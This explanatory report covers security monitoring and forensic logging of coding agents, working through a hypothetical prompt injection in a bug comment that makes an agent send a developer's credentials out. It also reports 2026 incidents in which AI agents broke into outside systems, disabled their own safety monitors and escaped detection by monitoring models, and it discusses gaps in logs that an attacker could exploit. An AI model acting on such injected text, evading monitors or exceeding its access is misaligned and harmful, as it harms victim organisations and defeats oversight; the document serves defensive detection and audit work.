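Claude Code can export every step of Ines's session, but it doesn't flag problems. According to Anthropic, it sends only raw events, and the company has to use its SIEM to establish a baseline of normal activity, link related sessions and raise alerts. The company therefore needs people to write the alert rules and know what to do when one matches.

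### From the laptop to the SIEM

The events are sent in OpenTelemetry's format, OTLP. Some SIEMs accept it directly, and a collector forwards the events to the others in a format they can read. Anthropic suggests checking the connection by submitting a prompt and searching the SIEM for the `user_prompt` event.

The events may still need processing after they arrive. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how Elastic's own security team collects them. Elastic's database stored every value as text by default, so analysts could search for a cost or a size but couldn't add the values up. Commands and MCP server names arrived together in one long string. The team had to convert the numeric values and the string before it could write useful rules.

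Niemi's published configuration sorts events by service name and recognises only "claude-code" and "cowork", another Anthropic agent. If a company copies it without adding the service name for the desktop app's Code tab, its rules may miss those sessions.

### Six alert rules

| Raise an alert when | Event | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A session switches to the mode that skips permission prompts | `permission_mode_changed` | A developer is working in a disposable container |
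| An MCP server connects that the company hasn't seen before | `mcp_server_connection` | A team has started using a new issue tracker |
| The agent reads a file of credentials, then contacts an unfamiliar address | Two `tool_result` events in one session | Tests load .env and call a new test server |
| One session has several refused commands within a few minutes | `tool_decision` with the decision "reject" | A developer is steering the agent by saying no |
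| A plugin comes from a source the company hasn't approved | `plugin_installed` or `plugin_loaded` | A developer is trying out a colleague's plugin |
| A machine stops sending events while the agent is still in use | None, so the rule has to check for missing events | The collector's password has expired |

The credential rule would have caught Ines's agent, but it works only with the tool details setting on. It should also match a single shell command that both reads the file and sends it. Linking the read and the send by `prompt.id` would miss a file that the agent read while answering an earlier prompt. Linking them by session catches that case but causes more false alarms.

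Elastic publishes a similar rule for AI programs that encode or compress data and then connect to the network, reasoning that legitimate work rarely follows this pattern. That seems optimistic for coding agents, which may compress files whenever they build a package. The rule would also have missed Ines's agent, because the agent sent the contents of .env without encoding or compressing them.

The `permission_mode_changed` event records only changes, so a session that starts with permission prompts turned off may never produce it. Elastic's rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* finds such sessions in endpoint records by matching Claude Code processes started with an option to skip the prompts.

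If the configuration rather than a person blocks five different commands with the same purpose, the agent may be trying to get around a restriction. But a broken permission prompt in an automated job looks the same in the log, so one bug could cause hundreds of false alerts.

`plugin_loaded` shows whether a plugin adds hooks or MCP servers. Analysts should look first at plugins that do, because hooks and MCP servers run outside the sandbox.

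Missing events are harder to interpret. Claude Code sends a metric whenever a session starts, so if the metrics keep coming without any events, someone has probably turned the events off. If both stop, the company needs endpoint records to find out whether Claude Code is still running. The cause may be a failed script. Some companies use one to fetch the collector's login details, and if it fails, the SIEM receives nothing from that session until the script works again. Agents can also turn off their own monitoring. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that this happened in two of OpenAI's internal coding jobs in October 2026.

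### Baselines for developers and repositories

Several of these rules depend on a baseline of normal activity. A developer's baseline might list the tools, MCP servers and permission modes they use, while a repository's might list the addresses, commands and files that sessions there usually involve.

The repository baseline is more useful in Ines's case. Her agent may contact dozens of websites in a week across all her work. But sessions on the spreadsheet export probably need only the bug tracker, a package registry and a test server, so any other address would stand out.

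To build such a baseline, the company has to turn on the setting that adds the repository's name to events. Claude Code works out the name once per session from the address of the project's remote copy, so a project without a remote copy has no name in the log. A new project also lacks a history to compare with.

Baselines that count activity work less well. A common method measures how far today's count x lies from the usual average μ, in units of the usual spread σ:

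z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose Ines's agent runs an average of 40 shell commands a day, with a standard deviation of 15. One day she asks it to rename a function throughout the code, and it runs 200:

z = (200 − 40) / 15 ≈ 10.7

If a person's activity rose that far above normal, an analyst would want to know why, but an agent may just be doing a large task. The theft added only one command to an ordinary day, so it scores about 0.07.

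Baselines built for people fit agents poorly in other ways too. Agents can work at night, several can run at once under one developer's name, and they may write a different command each time for the same job. They also work unusually fast, and Sysdig recorded 64 program launches in ten seconds.

Coding agents can also trigger false alarms from existing detection rules. A post titled *FP*, short for "false positive", on the forum of the security company Rapid7 describes a high-priority alert on Windows. Claude Code had searched for installed versions of Python with the pattern `python*`, and a detection rule treated the asterisk as an attempt to disguise a command. Excluding only that exact search is safer than ignoring everything that Claude Code starts, because the broader exclusion would also hide an attacker working through the agent.

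Baselines also go out of date quickly. Levine and colleagues report that the average number of tokens per request more than doubled in a year for Datadog's median customer, and that over 70% of organisations use three or more models. Within months, a baseline may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Levine and colleagues therefore treat an unusual session as something to investigate, not as proof of an attack. They also advise against security alerts based on cost or token use alone. Anthropic suggests alerts on both, which makes sense for controlling a budget.

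### How three companies handle their alerts

OpenAI uses an AI agent to review endpoint alerts about Codex and help the security team decide whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. People still check the agent's analysis, which is sensible because the tool results it reads could contain a prompt injection. OpenAI gives no figures for how many alerts the agent handles or how often it is wrong.

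At Datadog, Levine and colleagues look for combinations of events within a session. One of their rules matches when a prompt looks like an attempt to steal data and a tool in the same session returns sensitive data. They limited the rule to credentials and certain kinds of personal data, because an email address in the output could easily be routine. A match shows only a possible theft, so the analyst still needs another record showing that the data left, such as a network request.

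They also have a separate policy for AI agents that grade stored conversations. Those agents have to read old prompt injections, so they would keep triggering alerts under a rule written for chat agents.

Elastic's team starts from a suspicious tool call and retrieves the whole session. It then matches the agent's events with endpoint records by time and machine to compare what the agent ran with what happened on the laptop. This comparison would have helped in Elastic's investigation of the Mac with the open tunnel. Niemi orders the session's events by sequence number, although sorting by time is safer.

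Datadog and Elastic both sell monitoring, and neither reports how many attacks its rules caught or missed. Niemi says Elastic's team is still building its uses for the records. Both companies' methods are reasonable, but there is no published evidence yet that they work.

### Responding to the theft from Ines's laptop

Suppose the credential rule raises an alert about a minute after the theft, and an analyst opens it at about 09:30. The company should then act in this order:

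1. **Stop the agent.** It may already have told Ines that the bug is fixed, but programs it started could still be running. The analyst can use endpoint software to cut the laptop off from the network, which leaves its files intact. Ines shouldn't resume the session or start another one on bug 412, because the hidden passage is still in the comment.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** The payment key and the database password come first. If the log shows that the agent opened only .env, the company can stop there. Otherwise it should follow Elastic's advice for its permission rule and replace every API key and cloud credential that the developer's account could reach. It should also check whether anyone used the stolen ones after 09:14.
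3. **Preserve the transcript.** The analyst copies it from Ines's home folder to a place that only investigators can open, along with the agent's settings from that day. The raw text of the bug report needs saving too, because the attacker can edit or delete the comment.
4. **Search for the same text elsewhere.** The attacker may have left the passage in other bug reports or proposed changes. An attacker can easily reword it, so the search should include the outside address and the account that posted the comment. Network logs can show whether other laptops contacted the same address. An ordinary coding agent is a poor choice for this job, because it might follow the instructions it finds.
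5. **Check the commits.** The injected text may have asked for more than the keys. A reviewer should read everything that changed since the agent fetched the bug report, including AGENTS.md, build files and the list of packages, before anyone merges it. With tool details on, Claude Code's log identifies each commit the agent made through a shell command. Changes that Ines committed herself appear only in the project's history.

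Two people can do the second and third steps at the same time. An analyst working alone should revoke the keys first, because a thief can use them within minutes, while the transcript can normally wait.

If the attacker had a remote shell, as in 0DIN's demonstration, the list of credentials also includes the password for the company's collector, which anyone could use to send false events. This concern is realistic, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

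### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

That breach was one of several incidents in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic entered systems or took data without permission. The delays show what can happen to an alert after it arrives, but not how long an attack on an ordinary company would last, because most of the agents were under test, often with their usual safeguards off.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the agents' developer found out |
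|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's agents break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a review of old test runs | 24 July |
| An OpenAI agent spends money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI | September |

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. According to its August technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after a second alert, OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

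The alerts worked, but the people who received them didn't recognise how serious the activity was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the break-in to the agents three days later, while investigating a separate alert about its own systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced.

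Stopping the agents also took longer than ending one session on a laptop. Early on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents within two days. The evidence had been in its records for up to three months, and Anthropic says real-time monitoring of those logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

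Anthropic reached two of the three victim organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In one test, an agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems.

More cases came to light in the autumn. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, two of which OpenAI rated critical. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) adds that all four happened in June and that OpenAI discovered three of them only in August or September. In one of the critical cases, another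 AI model was checking the agent's answers but didn't consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI now sends its most serious alerts to someone at any hour, and expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This policy would probably have stopped the tests on 27 June. A company could pause a session like Ines's in the same way, but only when its most reliable detection rules raise the alert, because hundreds of false alarms a day would interrupt hundreds of developers.

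OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though that is easier to claim after studying the attack. The monitoring relies partly on the model's private reasoning. Claude Code removes this reasoning from everything it exports, so a company couldn't build the same system from Claude Code's logs.

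## What must a trace contain for an investigator to rely on it?

An analyst can cut a laptop off from the network on a mere suspicion, because a mistake costs the developer an hour or so. An investigator needs firmer evidence. Suppose the payment service asks Ines's company to explain in writing how its key got out. The company then has to answer four questions:

1. What text caused the agent to send the keys?
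2. Who authorised the agent to do it?
3. What data left the company?
4. Is the record complete?

### What ordinary events leave open

Claude Code's own events answer these questions only in part, even with every content setting on:

| Question | Default events | With full content | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The order of the tool calls | The stranger's comment and the command | A label showing that an outsider wrote the comment |
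| Authority | "Accepted", with the source "config" | The same | The rule that applied, and what Ines had allowed the agent to do |
| Data that left | Sizes of the command and its output | The command, and .env as the agent read it | The bytes that the laptop sent |
| Completeness | Sequence numbers | The same | A way to notice an action that the harness never recorded |

The gap in the third row matters when a command names a file instead of including its text. The file may have changed since the agent read it, and it may change again before anyone investigates. A hash of the file, taken when the command ran, would let an investigator match that version to a saved copy.

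Finding the step where a task went wrong is a simpler job, but it is also hard to do from existing traces. Shah and Kathrotia cite Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of logs from groups of agents that failed at a task. The best of the first three methods tested on it picked the right step in only 14.2% of cases. Researchers have since improved on those methods, and DeFA, a 2026 method that works backwards through the dependencies between steps, scored highest in its own comparison. The 14.2% figure isn't an estimate of how often a prompt injection investigation would succeed, because Who&When covers ordinary failures rather than attacks, and a low score can result from a weak method as well as an inadequate log.

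Other work that Shah and Kathrotia cite does identify problems with the logs. Kekatos and colleagues ran existing agent logs through a program that checks whether events follow rules about their order. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the program's general rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Bai and colleagues studied faulty security patches that had passed their tests. The mistake rarely started at the edit that introduced it, and judges agreed least about its origin when the trace kept only the final version of the file. A coding agent's trace should therefore also keep the intermediate versions of each file.

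### AgentTrace: operations, reasoning and context

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, divide an agent's records into three kinds:

- Operational records cover each function that the agent's program calls. They include the start, the end or error, the duration, and a summary of the input and result.
- Cognitive records cover the exchange with the model, including prompts, replies, and any reasoning or plan that the software can extract from a reply.
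- Contextual records cover contact with other systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access.

All three share a format that includes an identifier, a precise time, and the trace and span they belong to, so an investigator can match a piece of reasoning to the function call that followed it and the web request that resulted. The investigator can also tell that something stopped halfway when a start record has no matching end record.

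AgentTrace attaches to a Python agent by wrapping the agent's functions and patching common Python libraries. This suits agents that a company builds itself. AgentTrace would probably miss the web request in Ines's session, because a separate program started from a shell doesn't use the patched libraries. AlSayyad and colleagues say the overhead is low but report no measurements. If the export fails, AgentTrace writes to a local file, and a logging failure never stops the agent. Developers would want that, but it means an investigator can't assume that every action left a record.

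### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems

A company that runs several agents will want to search their records together, which is hard if each agent has its own field names. OpenTelemetry has therefore drafted common field names for AI systems, all starting with `gen_ai`. The draft defines separate spans for calling a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires a span for invoking an agent to name the operation and the provider. The span should also include the agent's identifier and version and the conversation's identifier, where these exist. Prompts, replies, standing instructions and tool descriptions are opt-in. OpenTelemetry recommends against recording tool descriptions by default because they can be long, but an investigator of Microsoft's hypothetical invoice attack would need them.

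If a company turns on the message format, it lists messages in the order the model received them and labels each tool result with the identifier of the call that produced it. In Ines's session, this would link the hidden passage to the command that fetched the bug report. But the conventions for agent spans have no field for who wrote a piece of text, how far to trust it, or who approved an action. The software that produces the record may also shorten messages.

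These names are not settled either. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One of them replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alert rule that uses the old name would stop matching without any error. OpenTelemetry asks older software to keep sending the old names until its user opts in to the new ones, so two agents in one company may use different names for the same thing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June, and that it had no official release by 21 August. Companies can use the names now, but they should expect to convert some fields in their collector. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, describes this conversion in its documentation.

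### What the model's own explanation is worth

Cognitive records contain the agent's explanation of why it acted, but that explanation proves only that the model produced those words. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and in their design the harness writes every record.

The agent's explanation of its actions is still a good lead. In the EPISTEME tests, the models' stated reasons revealed most of the cheating. An innocent explanation is much weaker evidence than a suspicious one, because the model may have mistaken a stranger's instruction for the user's. The absence of suspicious reasoning is even weaker evidence, since the model's private reasoning may be missing from the trace.

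Comparing texts gives better evidence. If the outside address appears in the stranger's comment and in nothing else the agent had received, the agent almost certainly got it from there. An investigator could also rerun the session in an isolated environment with fake keys, several times with the hidden passage and several times without it. If the agent sends the keys only when the passage is present, the passage is very likely the cause. These reruns require the same version of the model and the exact text it received, which compaction may have changed.

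### Recording what crosses each boundary

Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write a record whenever content moves between four places: the working context (the text the model currently has), the session history, the agent's long-term memory, and the environment of files and programs. They call each movement a state transfer. A transfer can go wrong by letting in unchecked content, losing something in a rewrite, or restoring an earlier state incompletely.

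| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Command output, a file or a web page enters the context | Source, trust and confidentiality labels, a hash of the text, the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Instruction files, tool descriptions and memories enter the context | A hash of each item, and the decision to admit each memory |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older text | Names and user restrictions that the summary kept or dropped, and where to find the full transcript |
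| Memory write | The agent saves text for later sessions | Sources and their labels, who wrote the entry, the result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges memories | The original entries, their authority, and any entries it replaced |
| Action | The agent runs a command or changes something | Tool, arguments, sources of the input, the approval and how often the agent has used it, the time |
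| Rollback | The harness returns to an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored files, transcript, memory and server cache, and effects that it can't undo |
| Delegation | A subagent receives part of the task | The task, its sources, the permissions passed on, the result |

An investigator could mostly establish the cause in Ines's session from the observation record, because it would mark the bug comment as untrusted before the model read it. The harness has to identify the source from the tool call, since an attacker can write "from the security team" in the text itself. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line like this defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

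If Ines had told the agent at the start never to contact outside addresses and it contacted one anyway, the compaction record would help an investigator tell whether the model ignored her instruction or no longer had it. In a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction programs kept an average of only 17% of users' restrictions.

Rollback is easy to overlook because the files look correct afterwards. However, a model server can cache text it has already processed, and text from an abandoned attempt may remain there. In another cited study, this leftover text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though it was no longer in the request. A company that uses a commercial model usually can't inspect this cache, so it should record the cache's state as unknown.

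The action record would link the web request to the sources of its input, giving the investigator a short list of texts to compare with the command. This link doesn't prove which source influenced the model, because the model had the whole context when it produced the command.

### What 240 test runs showed

Shah and Kathrotia built a version of this harness layer in Python and tested it on 240 runs. Half were harmless, and the rest contained planted faults of six kinds, with 20 runs each: a prompt injection with a forged source, a restriction lost in compaction, a memory that gained authority it shouldn't have, an old approval reused after a rollback, an incomplete rollback, and a subagent that exceeded its permissions or received untrusted data.

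| Records available | Faulty runs detected | False alarms in harmless runs | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans in OpenTelemetry's style | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with a model for some checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry spans caused so many false alarms because they had no lasting record of approvals, which made actions a user had approved look unauthorised. The fixed checks missed only cases where a summary reworded a restriction and lost it in the process, which a simple comparison of names can't detect.

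The researchers then removed fields from the full record to see which mattered. The share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between pieces of content, to 65.0% without approvals and cache identifiers, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of content before and after a rewrite.

Over 20,000 calls, writing a record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. These times exclude the checks that need a model, each of which adds a model call. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a session with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte, not counting stored transcripts.

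The detection rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because Shah and Kathrotia chose both the fields and the faults, and each kind of fault breaks something their format was designed to record. The test supports the claim that an investigator can't find a reused approval in a log without approvals, but it doesn't show that a company would catch 98% of real attacks. The researchers agree that live agents still need testing. Zero false alarms in 120 harmless runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, which would mean up to about 250 false alarms a day at a company with 10,000 harmless sessions a day.

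### Recording who passed authority to whom

A company can know exactly what an agent did without knowing on whose behalf it acted. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives an example in which one agent works on two assignments at once. The log contains six actions in Drive, Slack and Confluence, split across two traces. It is consistent with each trace being one assignment, but also with everything in Drive belonging to the first assignment and everything else to the second.

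Mishra and Sharad, who work for the log-analysis company Splunk, prove this. If no field in the log depends on the assignment, two different ways of dividing the actions produce the same log, and nobody can tell from the log which one is true. The result is close to a matter of definition, but it means the company can't work out the missing field afterwards, so something has to record it when the agent acts.

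A session number isn't enough to link all the actions in an assignment, because a subagent on another machine has its own session and a retry may start a new one. In the article's simulations, grouping actions by trace recovered a median of 6% and 4% of an assignment's actions in two of three kinds of work. It recovered all of them in the third, where each assignment happened to produce a single connected trace. The article's text and table disagree about which of the other methods produced which results, so the figures for those methods are hard to use.

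Their proposal gives every delegation, meaning every grant of authority to an agent, its own identifier. For a version of Ines's session in which the agent hands the bug report to a subagent, the company might store this:

| Delegation | Given by | Given to | Permitted | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Ines | Coding agent | Read and edit the export project, run its tests, read the bug tracker | None |
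| D2 | Coding agent | Subagent | Read bug 412 | D1 |

Each action's record then includes a delegation number, the person's login, the agent's own identifier, the tool, the time and a verb such as read, write or share. If the subagent contacts the outside address, the record includes its delegation number, D2. A search for D1 and everything below it returns the work of both agents. The list of permissions comes from Shah and Kathrotia's delegation record, and a fixed check can use it to confirm that D2 permits nothing that D1 doesn't.

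To make these records more trustworthy, a gateway between the agent and its tools should create the number and tie it to an authenticated login. Otherwise, an agent influenced by an attacker could claim somebody else's delegation. If the number is missing, the gateway should record "unknown" instead of leaving the field empty, so that nobody mistakes a broken log for an action without a delegation. In a small trial, this added 247 bytes per event and under 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of tool calls. The gateway can't record actions that bypass it.

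Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which an agent that retried or resumed a task carried out one approved action several times, each time with a new single-use token. The harness therefore has to count how many times an agent has used each approval and keep that count outside the prompt so that a rollback can't reset it.

Delegation records are less useful for coding agents than for agents that use separate tools for documents and chat. A gateway that doesn't inspect shell commands can only record each one as "invoke", whether it runs a test or sends out .env. If Ines starts the agent with all her own rights, D1 formally permits everything she can do, including sending the keys. The record would show that the agent acted under her authority, but not that she wanted the keys sent. An investigator needs both the delegation and the source of the text before telling anyone that Ines was not to blame.

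### What a hash chain proves

All of this depends on nobody having changed the records. A hash chain makes changes visible by computing a short code for each record from its contents and the code before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record i, h_i is its code, and ‖ joins two pieces. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output.

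A toy version is easy to check by hand. Suppose each record is a number, the chain starts from 0, and H multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the record and keeps the last three digits:

| Record | r_i | h_i |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fetches the bug report | 120 | 120 |
| Agent reads .env | 455 | 175 |
| Agent sends a web request | 187 | 612 |
| Agent runs the tests | 308 | 280 |

If somebody replaces the web request with a harmless command, numbered 201, the third code should be 626, but the log still contains 612. If they correct that code too, the fourth should then be 714, not 280. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every code from that point on.

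Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can do that and produce a valid chain that ends in 714. To detect this, the company has to keep a copy of the last code, 280, somewhere the log's administrator can't change it. Agent Flight Recorder, a system that Shah and Kathrotia cite, can publish such codes on a public ledger. On artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records and added about 48 microseconds per event. The copy also has to be recent, because if the last one dates from before the tests, somebody could cut off the final record and the shorter chain would pass every check.

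The chain can't reveal a record that the harness never wrote. Without the web request, the codes in the toy chain are 120, 175 and 733. If an attacker deleted the record afterwards, the company's copy would still be 280, which doesn't match 733. If the harness never recorded the request, the company's copy would also be 733, and everything would match. The chain also doesn't guarantee that a record is true, because a hostile program that sends false events gets valid codes for them.

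Chaining can also interfere with redaction, since removing a leaked password from a record invalidates every later code. The company can avoid this by keeping the text in a separate, restricted store and putting only a hash of the text in the chain. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain. For short secrets it should use a keyed hash, as with redaction.

### Looking for records that nobody wrote

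Shah and Kathrotia leave this problem open. Their design assumes an honest harness and a store that its operator doesn't rewrite. They acknowledge that an attacker could steer the agent to a channel the harness doesn't log, or flood the log with events.

A company can still look for gaps in its records. Every tool call that the model requested should have a result, a rejection or an error. Every subagent should have a parent. If the vendor's records include model requests from a machine, the company's own records should include events from that machine too. These checks can find missing records of work that left some other trace elsewhere in the records.

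To find the rest, an investigator needs a source that doesn't depend on the harness, such as endpoint software or the proxy. If one of these logged a connection from a program started directly or indirectly by Claude Code while no recorded tool call was running, either an earlier command left the program running in the background or a record is missing. Endpoint software can usually show when the program started, so the investigator can look for the command that started it.

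## What do laws and audit standards require, and what protects recorded developers?

In the table below, only non-binding guidance mentions AI agents by name. The binding rules apply to Ines's log because her company handles card payments and its customers want security audits. If the company is in Germany, EU law also protects the people in its records.

| Rule | Kind | Does it name AI agents? | What it asks of logs | Minimum period |
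|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Law | No, but its definition of an AI system covers them | Automatic event logs for high-risk systems | Six months |
| GDPR, Articles 5, 32 and 33 | Law | No | Security for personal data, records of breaches | None; it limits storage instead |
| PCI DSS, requirement 10 | Contract with the card industry | No | Logs of access to card data and related systems | 12 months, the latest three ready to search |
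| SOC 2 | Auditor's report | No | Monitoring, assessment of alerts, response | None |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Certificate | No | Logging, monitoring, masking, leakage prevention | None |
| NIST SP 800-53, AU controls | Binding on US federal agencies, optional for most others | No | Content, review, protection and retention of audit records | The organisation decides |
| Six agencies' advice on agents | Guidance | Yes | Broad logging and monitoring of agents | None |
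| OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications | Guidance | Yes | A list of risks to check against | None |

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and major changes, support the supplier's checks after sale, and let the customer monitor the system. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act prescribes no format or fields for other systems.

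Article 19 requires suppliers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of companies that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the companies' duty covers only logs under their control, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires them to keep.

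An ordinary coding agent is usually not high-risk under the Act, which classifies systems by their purpose. High-risk purposes include selecting job applicants and keeping a power supply safe, but not fixing a spreadsheet export. A company that uses an agent to write software for a high-risk product would need logs from the product, but the agent itself would presumably not be high-risk.

These duties don't apply yet, even to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Guides written before July give the old date of August 2026. Ines's company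 must already support AI literacy among staff who use AI, though, which could include teaching developers about prompt injection.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that system logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The difficulty of establishing what Ines had authorised is consistent with this. But Article 12 sets out the purposes of logging without specifying what logs must contain, so the minimum trace the paper proposes is an interpretation, not a legal requirement.

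### Contracts, audit reports and certificates

PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, applies to systems that store, process or transmit card data, and to systems that could affect their security. Ines's laptop might be covered because it holds a live payment key. Requirement 10.2.2 requires each log record to identify the user, the type of event, the time, whether the event succeeded, where it came from, and the data or system it affected. Claude Code's default events cover most of this when the developer signs in with a Claude account, but the company would need the tool details setting or endpoint records to identify the affected data or system.

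The same standard makes full content logging risky. It requires companies to make stored card numbers unreadable, in logs as well as databases, and forbids storing a card's security code after the payment has been authorised, even if encrypted. If an agent prints a customer's payment record while testing, a log of its output could break both rules.

SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. Criterion CC7.2 covers monitoring for anomalies, CC7.3 covers assessing security events, and CC7.4 covers responding to them. In a Type 2 report, the auditor checks whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months, and asks for samples from any part of it. The criteria set no retention period, but Claude Code's transcripts disappear after 30 days by default and OpenAI's compliance records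 after 30 days by design, so neither can supply older samples.

Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001 for how they manage security. Its Annex A includes controls for deleting information (8.10), masking data (8.11), preventing leaks (8.12), logging (8.15) and monitoring (8.16). A company chooses controls based on its risks and has to justify any it leaves out. An auditor could reasonably ask why a company logs its servers but not a coding agent that can read the same secrets.

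NIST, the US standards agency, goes into more detail in its audit controls. AU-3 specifies what a record must contain, AU-6 covers review, AU-9 protects records from change and deletion, and AU-11 requires the organisation to set a retention period long enough for later investigations. An optional addition, AU-3(3), limits the personal information in audit records, so developers can also cite the standard to argue against recording everything.

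### What an auditor asks to see

Auditors want a written policy and proof that the control worked on a particular day. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* applies this to human oversight of high-risk systems, where the evidence is a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, who hears about it next, and a record of what happened. An organisation chart isn't enough. The same evidence would answer most questions about how a company handles alerts from coding agents.

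| Evidence | Record that supplies it | Where the request comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine with an agent sends its logs | List of managed machines, compared with `managed_settings_resolved` events | ISO 8.15, AU-12 |
| Who did what, to which file or system | `tool_result` events with tool details, matched with endpoint records | PCI DSS 10.2.2, AU-3 |
| Why the harness allowed an action | `tool_decision` event and a saved copy of that day's settings | SOC 2 CC6.1 |
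| Somebody reviewed the alerts | SIEM case with the reviewer's name, decision and time | PCI DSS 10.4, SOC 2 CC7.3 |
| Nobody altered the log | Hash chain with its last code stored elsewhere, list of people with write access | PCI DSS 10.3, AU-9 |
| The records last as long as the policy says | A session from the start of the period, retrieved on request | PCI DSS 10.5.1, AU-11 |
| Secrets don't reach the log | Result of the latest test with a fake key | ISO 8.11 |
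| The company limits where data can go | Proxy's allowlist and its log of refused requests | ISO 8.12 |
| Developers know what the company records | Dated notice, privacy assessment, works council agreement | GDPR Articles 13 and 35 |

Several of these records come from outside the harness, so a company that relies only on Claude Code's export would fail parts of the audit. The copy of that day's settings is the hardest record to supply afterwards.

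### Guidance written for agents

The six national agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, recommend far more than the certificates require. They recommend practices such as logging changes to an agent's identity and privileges, recording which information each tool retrieved, and comparing the agent's own reports with independent monitoring. They also want companies to decide in writing who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk.

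Some of this advice is hard to follow with current products. The agencies want companies to monitor an agent's internal reasoning, which Claude Code removes from its exports. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can read a live payment key hardly fits that description, so a company following the guidance would have to remove that access. The agencies acknowledge that comprehensive logs are large, repetitive and hard to search, and recommend storage-efficient logging, but they give no retention period.

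They also refer companies to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The first risk on that list is goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, as the comment on bug 412 did. An auditor can use the list to check whether a company has considered the main attacks, but not to find out which log fields would reveal them.

NIST is planning something closer to an audit checklist. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes adapting existing NIST controls to several kinds of AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. After an update in October 2026, the project still listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. Until that month it was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, so a search may need both names.

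### The security team's case and Ines's case

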